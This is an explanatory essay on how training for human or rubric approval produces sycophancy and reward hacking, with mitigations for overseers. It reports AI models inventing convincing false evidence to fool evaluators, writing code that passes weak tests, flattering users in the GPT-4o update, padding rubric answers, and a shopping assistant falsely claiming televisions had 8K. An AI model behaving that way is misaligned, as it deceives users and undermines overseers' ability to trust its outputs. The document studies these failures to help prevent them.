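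Reinforcement learning applies similar pressure without generating a batch each time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of RLHF that multiplies the probability of each response by exp(β × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger β means stronger training. Under this rule, a moderate preference among judges can produce a strong habit in the model. Suppose that a model agrees with users' false beliefs 20% of the time, and that the reward model scores agreement one point above correction, which corresponds to judges preferring agreement 73% of the time. The trained model agrees about 40% of the time at β = 1 and about 83% at β = 3.

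To measure how common such a bias is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and used public reward models to score 64 replies that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the reply the reward model scored highest out of n made a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. On the other questions, it made the model less sycophantic. Selection amplifies a judge's good preferences as well as bad ones, so training on human choices can work well where people reliably prefer the better answer.

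### Does training make people worse judges?

Training may find answers that exploit quirks in a reward model but that people would see through. More worryingly, it may also find answers that fool people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the first systematic study of the question.

In one task, a small language model picked one of two answers to a question about a long text and argued for it. In the other, a model wrote a program. The researchers trained one version of the first model with a reward model built for this task and another with a general one built from people's choices between chatbots. They rewarded the second model for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering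 had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
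| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They worked as hard as before, using the full three minutes on questions and spending slightly longer on programs. The trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics. Its programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

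Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll in ICLR Blogposts, reports that the study's code cut the texts from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500 during training. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The reward model didn't see the text at all. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its score only by making its answers more convincing.

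Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward. They supplied the whole text to both models, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward hacking, where the score rises while real quality falls, disappeared. Reward hacking also disappeared when they used the newer model but kept the cuts to the text, although accuracy then stayed near chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, test the task-specific reward or retrain the programming model. They would be somewhat surprised if the cuts they found in the programming work explained most of the effect there.

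Wen's team replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many developers also cut long texts and that people with little time can't check a long text either. This is a fair reason to use an uninformed judge, but a weaker reason to use an uninformed agent. Together, the two studies suggest that training rewards persuasion when neither the agent nor the judge can find the truth, and that it may reward accuracy when both can. Nobody has yet measured how often people are fooled after an informed agent is trained to satisfy an uninformed judge, the combination that should most worry overseers of capable agents.

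The critics accept that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them. They say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

### Users like being told they are right

Users are unusual judges because the agent's answer is often about them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how this affects users' ratings.

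In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot sided with half of them. Afterwards, those people felt about 25% more in the right than the others and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. Two experiments with imaginary conflicts gave similar results, and rated quality differed by up to 15%. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "honest". Telling them that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their trust in it but not its influence on them.

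According to the 2025 preprint of the same study, the researchers told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference in ratings could come from dislike of being scolded. The study had no neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The participants' conflicts were also ambiguous, so some participants may well have been in the right.

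Even so, 9% is enough to matter in training. In a single conversation, it is about half a point on a seven-point scale, which a company might reasonably ignore. But training on these ratings gives the assistant a small reward for taking the user's side in every conversation about a conflict. The man with the estranged brother, for example, would probably have rated his conversation highly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

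OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes something like this happening publicly with ChatGPT. The company was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Before a release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, safety tests and A/B tests, which compare the ratings and usage of a small group of users trying the new version with everyone else's. Experienced staff also talked to each new model in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". The automated evaluations of the new version generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were concerned about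 tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI's written guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but it had no release test for it.

OpenAI chose to release an update with good metrics despite a few people's misgivings. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

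OpenAI initially said that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the users' ratings had probably made the problem worse. It said the release was "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about behaviour block future releases even when the metrics look good.

A user's thumbs-up is an overall impression, as the testers' judgment was, so the disagreement between users and testers doesn't show that intuition beats measurement. The users' impressions had helped to train the model, so a test that counted users' approval was partly measuring how well the training had worked. The testers' impressions hadn't been used as a reward, and the testers knew the guidelines and could compare the model with earlier versions. Users were also rating answers to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this produces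 more sycophancy than having other people rate the answers, because a rater who shares the mistake in the question will prefer the answer that repeats it.

The episode doesn't show how much weight such feelings deserve. We know about it because the release went badly, and OpenAI has much less reason to write about an update that bothered its testers but turned out fine. If one update in ten were bad, and testers felt uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 30% of good ones, only 23% of their warnings would be right. Such a warning would be a poor reason to cancel a release but a good reason to delay it for a week to find out what is bothering the testers. OpenAI could estimate the real share of correct warnings by recording every such feeling before release and checking later which updates turned out to be bad.

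### Whether rubrics hold up better

A company might hope to avoid this by training on rubric scores, since flattery can't satisfy a list of requirements. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. An LLM judge marked the answers during training. Three stronger LLM judges not used in training then marked them again with the same rubrics.

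With a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, the training judge's scores rose steeply while the outside panel's scores rose much less. On the medical questions, all three outside judges rejected a growing share of the rubric items that the model newly passed at each stage of training, from 39% to 65%. With a stronger training judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge gave credit when an answer met half of a two-part requirement, implied something it should have stated, or merely mentioned the right topic.

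The other problem was in the rubrics themselves, and a better judge didn't solve it. The outside judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model met the rubrics by including more and more in its answers, which gained about one point for completeness on a seven-point scale but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

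Mahmoud and colleagues found a likely reason in the rubrics. About 90% of the points rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding a fault. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than to list all the ways an answer could mislead. The evidence is limited because no people compared the answers, the outside judges may simply like short ones, and the researchers did only one training run for each setup. Still, rubrics have a real advantage over reward models, because an overseer can count the points in a rubric, which is impossible with a reward model, and correct an imbalance like this one.

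Several later papers try to make such corrections. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses how an agent can make up for missing a vital item by collecting easy ones. The brother conversation could pass in the same way if the rubric were padded with items that everything passes. The paper proposes grouping items so that the agent earns a group's points only if it meets every item in the group. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of items at each training step, which makes it harder for the agent to tailor its answers to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts.

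*MetaRubric* (2026) includes a simple test that any company could copy. The test deletes the part of an answer that supposedly earned a point and checks whether the judge still awards the point. If so, the judge wasn't relying on that passage.

These methods make it harder to earn points without doing what the items require. None of them can protect behavior that no item covers, such as leaving the decision with the user. Training might even discourage this behavior if users who hand over their decisions finish more tasks.

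### Keeping part of the test out of training

In both the GPT-4o release and the rubric study, the useful warning came from judges whose verdicts hadn't been used to train the model. In the GPT-4o case, both these judges and the misled users relied on overall impressions, so the form of the judgment mattered less than its independence from the training signal. An overseer can reserve some reviewers and rubric items for testing.

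Judges kept out of training should also differ from the training judges in ways that matter, for example by having more time, other expertise or access to the agent's logs. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had played no part in the training, but the trained models still fooled them because the evaluators had the same weaknesses as the people whose judgments the reward imitated. Adding more judges of the same kind helps less. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites research in which combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it.

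Reserved reviewers' ratings also become less reliable with reuse. If a company trains ten versions of its assistant and releases the one these reviewers like best, it has chosen that version partly because of their mistakes. Under the equal bell curves described earlier, half of the winner's apparent lead over the average version would be error. The company could have the winner, and only the winner, judged by another reviewer who took no part in the choice. It should also avoid sending a failed version back for small changes until it passes.

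Fresh samples solve a different problem. As training changes the agent, it produces outputs unlike those the reward model learned from, and the model scores them less reliably. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by having people compare new clips as training went on. In the example with the manipulative replies, one round of new labels would be enough if people recognised those replies as bad, but not if the reviewer herself gives them a 5, because the new labels would repeat her mistake.

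Stopping early can limit the damage, but the training score doesn't show when to stop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, that score was still at or near its highest at the end, long after the outside panel's scores had peaked. They found a signal that is easier to obtain than the panel's scores. It is the gap between how likely the model is to write a given answer with the rubric and without it. Once that gap stops shrinking, the model has stopped learning what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, this happened within 100 training steps of the panel's peak. Like the panel, this signal doesn't detect faults that the rubric leaves out.

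### Waiting to see what happens

An overseer can also delay the rating until the consequences are known. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant that could see every product's features while the customer could not. During training, language models rated one version straight after the conversation, and the other only after a language model had simulated what happened following the purchase. The version trained on immediate ratings learned, for example, to tell a customer who needed 8K that two televisions had it when neither did.

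The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of the two versions. Participants rated the assistant, found out whether their purchase met their needs, and then rated the assistant again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

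The two assistants' ratings were almost the same before the outcome, so a company that asked for ratings only then would not have known that one assistant was deceiving its customers. Simulated outcomes helped, even though the simulation could be wrong, because they didn't depend on what the assistant had told the customer about the television.

This works best when the need is clear and the outcome is a fact, such as a screen's resolution. Liang and colleagues expect harder cases, where effects unfold in many stages, to need more elaborate simulations. Some consequences also take years to appear.

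The company could ask the man in a month whether he is glad he wrote to his estranged brother, but his answer might still reflect what the assistant had told him. Cheng and colleagues found that people left sycophantic conversations more certain that they were right. The brother's reaction wouldn't be independent of the assistant either, since the assistant wrote the letter.
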